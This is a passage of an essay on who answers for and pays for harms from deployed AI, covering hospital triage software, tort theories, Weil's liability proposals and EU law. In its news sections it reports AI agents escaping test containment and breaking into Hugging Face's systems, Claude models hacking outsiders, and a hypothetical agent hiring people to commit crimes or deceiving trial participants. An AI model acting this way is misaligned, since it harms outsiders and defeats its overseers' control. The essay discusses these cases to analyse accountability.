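Suppose each lorry driver has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing a pedestrian without being at fault (the figures are invented). Over a forty-year career, that is a chance of about 0.2%, so a driver has little reason to expect to kill anyone. A haulage company with 10,000 drivers should expect one such death every two years, and its chance of going ten years without any is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A driver who kills a child this way has had terrible luck, but the company hasn't had bad luck, because it should have expected deaths at about this rate.

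Someone who deploys an AI system widely is in the company's position, and so was the hospital board. It would therefore be misleading for the board to give the driver's answer, that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. An honest answer would be closer to saying, "We expected about one patient a year to die like this, and we went ahead because we expected to save four." That would be terrible to say to the dead woman's daughter, but it would let her challenge the decision. She could ask where the figures came from, whether her mother was in more danger than most patients, and why nobody told them about the software.

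What the board owes her beyond that depends on what kind of risk it took.

Suppose the risk was unjustified because the board had turned down a cheap alarm that would have caught the error. The board then owes the daughter an admission that it was wrong, an apology and a working alarm. Blame is appropriate unless the board has an excuse, such as a supplier's false assurance that the alarm didn't work. The other patients have a complaint too, even those who weren't harmed, because the board exposed them to a danger it should have removed. The hospital that made the same decision but was lucky that year is equally at fault. No patient died as a result, but the hospital still has to explain its decision to its patients and install the alarm.

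In the original case, the risk was justified and everyone took care. Baum and colleagues hold that the person in charge should then answer for the harm without being blamed. The board owes the daughter a truthful explanation of its decision, and it should acknowledge that her mother was the one harmed by it. An apology is more difficult. The board can say it is sorry for her mother's death, but if it says it was wrong to install the software and keeps the software running, the daughter has no reason to believe the board.

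The board must also check whether the death fits what it predicted. One death in the first year does. But if the estimate of one a year was right, the chance of three or more in the first month was only about 1 in 11,000. If that happened, the board could no longer say the deaths came from the risk it had accepted, because its estimate was probably too low. Keeping the software running while it investigated would be a new decision that needed its own justification.

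The doctor may need something from other people as well. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should find blame-free ways to respond to people who cause harm without fault, and looks to tort law and restorative justice for ideas. In restorative justice, the person who caused a harm and those who suffered it usually meet and talk. Such a meeting could let the doctor say, "I was the one who left her in the waiting room," without colleagues hurrying to say it could have happened to anyone. But it would be wrong for the hospital to send the doctor instead of a board member, because the doctor can't explain why the hospital installed the software.

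Sometimes a deployer couldn't have foreseen even the type of harm. Suppose the triage screen flickers at a rate that every safety standard allows, and sets off a seizure in a patient whose form of epilepsy is new to medicine. The hospital could hardly have had an obligation to guard specifically against that, so the seizure may fall outside Kiener's condition. Because he presents the condition as sufficient, not necessary, he could still allow other grounds for answerability. The hospital should still look after the patient, tell her what it knows and warn everyone else who uses the same screen. Once it knows about the danger, a second seizure would be foreseeable.

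The more specifically deployers describe a harm, the more often they can use this defence, because almost every accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. Kiener mentions a case in which Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Perhaps nobody at Amazon had imagined those words, but anyone who sells a talking machine for family homes can foresee that it might tell a child to do something dangerous. Similarly, the lorry driver couldn't have foreseen that this child would run out at this moment, but he had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians in general. It seems fairest to judge a deployer in the same way, by the broad type of harm that a careful person in its position would have foreseen.

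### "I take responsibility"

On October 21, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly to nine criticisms of the company listed by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026) quotes him in the headline *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei took responsibility for three of the nine items and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better. One was a letter to Congress that called incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a description Anthropic later walked back. The others were a comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a draft bill that would have overridden much state law.

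Amodei's position here differs from the lorry driver's because he told Calvin that some of the examples were mistakes by Anthropic. People who admit a mistake acknowledge responsibility they already had. When they say "I take responsibility", they mean roughly "we got this wrong". They commit themselves to saying what was wrong and putting it right where possible, and they can't then complain about fair criticism.

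Saying "I take responsibility" can do more when the mistake was somebody else's. A chief executive who takes responsibility for a letter that a colleague drafted can tell critics to leave the colleague alone and direct their questions to the chief executive. This is close to what Enoch and Kiener have in mind, and it protects junior staff from becoming the moral crumple zone. But it invites further questions, and a chief executive who says the words to end the conversation hasn't taken responsibility.

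Mowshowitz also reads Amodei as suggesting that a few errors like these don't show that the company is doing badly, because the right number of errors isn't zero. The hospital board reasons the same way when it regrets a death and defends the policy behind it. The reasoning is sound if the errors come from doing something worthwhile and would take a lot of effort to prevent. Moving fast may sometimes justify a clumsy comment, but it is a weaker defence of a misleading letter to Congress about a safety incident, because the harm of getting such a letter wrong outweighs the little time needed to check it.

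The easiest way to judge whether an executive means these words is to see what happens when someone asks for details. On August 10, a member of Congress had asked Amodei about several cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models, and the company replied on August 24. A second letter, dated September 2 and published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), calls that reply "insufficient". The letter says Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. In particular, the company had not addressed how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the environment meant to restrict it.

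A company that owes an answer may not owe every document, because logs of an attack may contain private data or details that would help other attackers. Withholding a number is much harder to justify on those grounds. If Anthropic doesn't know the number, it could say so, which would also be informative.

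## Who should pay when nobody was at fault?

An honest explanation may matter more to the dead woman's daughter than money, but it won't replace her mother's wages. Doing nothing is also a choice about who pays, because the daughter bears that loss unless a rule moves it to the hospital, the developer or the public.

### The Hand formula

In most injury cases, a court moves the loss only if the defendant was negligent. The best-known test of negligence comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on its burden (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

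B < P × L.

For a precaution that prevents only some accidents, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability. At HSE's prices, the triage system does about £1.75 million of harm a year, and the second check considered earlier would prevent half of it, so P × L is about £875,000. If the check costs £500,000, a hospital that goes without it is negligent and owes compensation to the patients whom the check would have saved. If it costs £2 million, the hospital may leave it out. (ALARP could still require it, because a cost of a little over twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.)

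In the original case, the hospital had taken every precaution that passes this test, so the daughter's claim fails. But her loss is as large as if the board had been careless.

Negligence law also examines only part of what a defendant did. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court would ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts to treat AI cases in much the same way. If a developer ran the standard tests and someone later bypassed the model's safeguards to carry out a huge scam, the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. The court would probably not consider whether it was reasonable to release such a model at all.

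### Payment without fault

Strict liability makes whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. American courts apply it to activities that are uncommon and very dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If a court treated the triage system this way, the daughter would not have to show that anyone made a mistake.

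One might expect strict liability to make the hospital buy more safeguards, but a hospital that cared only about its budget would make the same choice about the second check under either rule:

| Yearly cost of the check | Hospital's cheapest choice | Harm that remains | Who bears it under negligence | Who bears it under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500,000 | Install it | £875,000 | Patients and families | Hospital |
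| £2 million | Do without it | £1.75 million | Patients and families | Hospital |

However, strict liability can change how much of the activity takes place. Suppose a company's delivery robots earn £2 a trip and cause an average of £3 of injuries a trip, even with every worthwhile precaution. Under negligence, the company keeps running them because other people bear the £3. Under strict liability, it stops, which is the right result unless each trip brings other people at least £1 of benefit that the company can't charge for.

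Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. As things stand, it doesn't help the daughter, because the doctor committed no wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a policy argument for treating software as an employee. If a company has to pay for a careless clerk's mistake but not for the same mistake by an AI agent, it has a reason to replace the clerk with the agent. But a court would need some standard for software mistakes, and the obvious one is what a careful person in the same job would have done. By that standard, the hospital would pay for the software's obvious errors but not for the torn aorta.

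A no-fault fund pays victims without anyone having to sue. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in return they mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. The United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. Like the triage system, vaccines benefit most people and badly harm a few, often through nobody's fault. Spread over the hospital's 50,000 patients, the £1.75 million comes to £35 each.

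The hospital has less reason to reduce its errors if the fund charges every hospital the same, so contributions should rise with a hospital's error rate. Even a no-fault fund has to decide what caused the harm. Many people with a torn aorta die despite prompt surgery, so the fund would need a rule for a patient who might have died even if ranked correctly.

### Who gained, and who was in danger

In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré compared acting to placing bets. He argued that because people take the credit and the profits when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, it is fair that they also bear the losses when their actions turn out badly, even if they were careful. He thought that most people gain from this arrangement over a lifetime. But he thought people should be legally liable without fault only if their activity also carried a special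 risk of harm.

Honoré's argument fits a driverless taxi company well, since the company collects the fares. It is harsher on the lorry driver, whose wages are tiny compared with the cost of a death, and applies more naturally to the haulage company, which profits from all its drivers' trips. At the hospital, the four patients a year who would otherwise have died gain most. The developer should perhaps pay something out of its licence fees, but if the people who gain from a risk should bear its losses, patients as a group should pay much of the bill, which is an argument for a fund.

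In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), George Fletcher argued that people should receive compensation for harm from a risk that is greater than, and different from, the risks they impose in return. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, so neither should have to pay for an accident that was not their fault. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so the plane's owner should pay if it crashes into them, even if nobody was at fault.

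Under Fletcher's test, a driverless taxi company such as Waymo should pay an injured pedestrian without any proof of fault. An injured motorist has a weaker claim, because human drivers endanger Waymo's passengers at least as much as Waymo's cars endanger those drivers. But patients pose almost no danger to a hospital, so the test oddly seems to require the hospital to pay for every side effect of every well-chosen treatment. It makes more sense to also count what the person at risk stood to gain, which weakens the patients' claim but not the pedestrian's.

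### Fifty cents before or $500,000 after

Contractualists should have no trouble explaining why Jeb deserves compensation. Jeb is an Amish farmer in an example that Endörfer discusses. He never flies, but he lives under a flight path, and a piece falls off a plane and costs him his left arm. Ten million people live under such paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an injury like this in their lifetime. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. There are two ways to spend the same money:

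- pay $500,000 to each person whom debris injures, and nothing to anyone else
- pay $0.50 to everyone under a flight path, and nothing more to anyone

With ten expected injuries, either scheme should cost $5 million. Before anyone is hurt, the two are also worth the same to each person, because a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 has an expected value of $0.50. Ex ante contractualism, which judges a risk by people's prospects, therefore gives nobody a reason to insist on payment after the injury. If the second scheme paid each person a dollar instead of 50 cents, everyone should prefer it. Jeb, who loses an arm, would then get a dollar and have no further claim, a result Endörfer calls callous.

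A defender of the ex ante view could add a separate duty to help people in serious need. A modest duty would require someone to drive Jeb to a hospital but not to replace his lost income. If the duty is generous enough to be worth $500,000 to him, ex post contractualists can appeal to it too. They could then permit air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

People under the flight path might also prefer the larger payment because they dislike risk or fear going uncompensated. Endörfer replies that enough money in advance would outweigh this, and gives $10,000 as an example. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers, who could fairly object, but hardly anyone would hold out for so much over a one-in-a-million risk. Paying each person $5 would cost 50 cents a passenger, so Endörfer's objection still holds. Offering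 both payments doesn't avoid it either, because the airlines could then offer everyone a dollar to give up both.

Endörfer concludes that contractualists should judge by outcomes instead. Compensation answers much of the usual objection that this would forbid flying. Once Jeb receives enough to make up for his injury, the people who would have to give up flying have the strongest remaining objection, so the payment helps make flying permissible.

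Compensation doesn't make everything permissible. Nobody may aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, even if they pay for the damage afterwards. If compensation would ruin the people who have to pay it, they can object too, and the activity should probably stop. No payment makes up for death. Endörfer allows a deadly activity if it prevents more deaths than it causes, as when ambulances ignore ordinary traffic rules. Otherwise he accepts that his view has some demanding consequences, such as having to move flight paths away from homes.

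The triage system passes this test because it saves more lives than it loses. It therefore seems permissible whether or not anyone compensates the daughter, but a contractualist can still compare a principle that allows the system with compensation to one that allows it without. The daughter's objection to receiving nothing is much stronger than a patient's objection to paying, because she would lose years of financial support and each patient would pay about £35.

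### Would strict liability stop useful products?

The most common objection to strict liability is that it deters companies from making things people need. Weil replies that if a product's benefits exceed its harms, customers should be willing to pay a price that includes the cost of those harms, so liability would stop only the products that do more harm than good. He adds that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new precautions, whereas under a negligence rule they gain only from adopting well-established ones. This difference matters for AI because nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough.

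Higher prices work less well when the benefits go to people who aren't customers. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes, each costing $100,000, and courts would find a driver negligent in 600 of them. The drivers and their insurers would pay $60 million. A driverless fleet that had 700 crashes over the same distance and had to pay for all of them would owe $70 million. The fleet would owe more despite having 300 fewer crashes, and the people who avoided those crashes would have no reason to pay the company.

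*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) recommends that governments pay for such benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits, instead of letting companies leave their victims unpaid. A simpler remedy in this example is to apply strict liability to human drivers too. They would then owe $100 million, and the safer fleet would have the advantage. On its actual record, Waymo would pay less even under the unequal rule, at $18 million for 180 crashes. The objection is therefore strongest for a new technology that is only a little safer than what it replaces.

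### When no company could pay

A company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion. If its AI system causes $5 trillion of damage, its victims will go largely uncompensated, and the risk of an even larger disaster gives the company no additional financial reason to be careful. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of this kind.

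Since courts can't collect the money after a catastrophe, Weil wants them to collect it after near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that chance is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

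so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The sum is probably too low for Weil's own purpose, because it would make the company bear the full expected harm only if every such deployment ended in a near miss. If one in ten did, the company would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion instead. As near misses become rarer, the awards must grow, until no company could pay those either. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

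Companies might also learn to avoid near misses without reducing the danger of a catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that liability could have this effect. He would therefore base damages on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk. A company should then gain little from teaching its model to stop telling small lies without addressing whatever might lead it to tell a large one.

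American courts would also have to change their rules. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. The example also gives $2 billion to a hundred people for a danger that everyone faced. It would be fairer to pay them for their injuries and put the rest into a fund for safety research or future victims.

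Weil's other proposal is to make developers carry insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover its model, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, couldn't deploy it. This would make the developer pay for the risk from the start, and an outsider with money at stake would have to examine the model first. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes. They might refuse to cover any advanced model out of caution, or carelessly charge too little.

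Critics doubt that lawsuits should play such a large role. By Weil's account, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should mainly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for advanced AI. They worry that tort law changes too slowly and that a reckless developer may ignore the threat of a lawsuit. They suggest a possible model in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, leaving the public to bear any losses above the cap.

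Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He seems right, because a cap removes the developer's financial incentive to avoid the outcomes that matter most. His critics are right about a more basic problem. Under Weil's proposal, a court must estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a near miss, while a regulator must estimate it before anything has gone wrong. The court has better evidence but may get it too late.

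### Why punishment is different

Most legal systems allow courts to order compensation without fault but usually require fault for serious punishment. One reason is that punishment condemns, so convicting a careful doctor would treat her as a wrongdoer when she isn't one. Punishment would also add a new harm to the one that has already happened, whereas compensation only decides who bears a loss that somebody must bear anyway. People can share that loss through insurance, which they can't do with a prison sentence.

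Hart also argued that people should have a fair chance to avoid punishment by choosing to obey the law. The lorry driver obeyed the law and still killed a child. If he could go to prison for that, he could protect himself only by never driving.

This requirement of fault could leave some AI crimes without a culprit. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an AI agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. These workers may not know they are helping to commit a crime, and the law doesn't recognise an AI as having a guilty mind. Krook proposes strict liability offences for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the public suffers harm.

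Many countries already have such offences for speeding or selling unsafe food, and usually punish them with a fine. For a large developer, such a fine is close to a fee for running a risk. Giving a courier a criminal record for delivering an ordinary-looking parcel is much harder to defend, and would do less for the victim than compensation from the company that built the agent. Weil's punitive damages are also easier to defend as a charge for risk than as punishment, since he would impose them on companies that had taken reasonable care.

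### What European law will cover

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products newly marketed in the EU from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for deaths, injuries and some other damage caused by defective products, without requiring victims to prove negligence. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them, and a contract cannot remove the victim's rights.

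The victim must still prove a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety the law requires or people are entitled to expect. A car whose brakes fail is plainly defective, but triage software that misses one dangerously ill patient in 1,000 may not be. If comparable systems and most nurses would also have missed the torn aorta, a court could decide that nobody was entitled to expect better, and the daughter would again get nothing. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself make the software defective.

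The Directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This could become a common defence in cases about neural networks, but it doesn't cover a defect that the company missed only because it didn't look.

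These rules don't cover some deployers, such as a hospital that buys its software and leaves it unchanged, because they aren't manufacturers. A company that develops a product for its own use does count as a manufacturer, which probably includes a driverless taxi company that writes its own driving software. The Directive allows but doesn't require governments to set up funds for victims who can't collect because the liable company is bankrupt or nobody is liable.

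The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims prove fault, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. It wouldn't have helped the daughter, who has no carelessness to prove. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable.

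The charger is a poor example of what is missing, because the Product Liability Directive already covers defective software that injures someone at home. Van Sparrentak's demand that liability cover testing and development addresses a real gap, because the Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in commercial use. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also notes a growing debate about harm that AI agents cause before they are sold. The Directive compensates only individuals, and not for property they use solely for work, so a business attacked by another company's experimental AI would have to rely on other laws.

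### California's suit against OpenAI

That happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack and misled the public about its safeguards.

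If California's allegations are true, OpenAI was therefore at fault, even if each step the agents took was unpredictable. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932, when tugboat owners argued that few tugs carried radios that could have warned them of a storm. He held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's defence would be stronger if it could show that no available precaution would have prevented the attack.

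The state is suing under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, whose main purpose is not to compensate victims. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and court orders to end the practices. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation could produce a vastly larger sum. Either way, Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the attack.

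### Where the blame goes when the AI can't take it

Jurors in an ordinary injury case often divide the fault into percentages, which determine how much each party pays. They can't assign any to an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the blame they would otherwise have given the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four written cases: a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again.

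About 36% of the participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them began with the same figures for the leaked manuscript but moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
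| Another, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The usual American rule reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $90,000 under the first participant's verdict and only $75,000 under the last. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, the victim would recover nothing under any of the three verdicts.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this movement in two ways. The first measure assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's share. By that standard, some of the blame went to the wrong party in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). But this includes participants who scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which is not obviously wrong. The second measure counts only larger shifts towards the victim or the user, which occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second figure is therefore better evidence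 that people are treating someone unfairly.

Every group had the AI as an option at some point, so the experiment can't show that real jurors, who never have that option, blame victims more than they should. The participants also decided without hearing evidence or discussing the case with other jurors.

In the last round, the researchers explained legal rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change the compensation. One rule bars victims from any compensation once their share of the fault reaches 50%. A calculator showed participants what their percentages would mean in dollars. Few of them took the chance to help the victim. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, one of them to the victim's disadvantage, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without thresholds.

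Nguyen and colleagues propose that victims should be able to collect everything they are owed from any one careless deployer or user, so that they still get paid when blame shifts to a user with no money. This wouldn't have helped in the 23 answers where the extra blame went only to the victim. Strict liability wouldn't fully solve this either, because even the EU's new rules let a court reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault.
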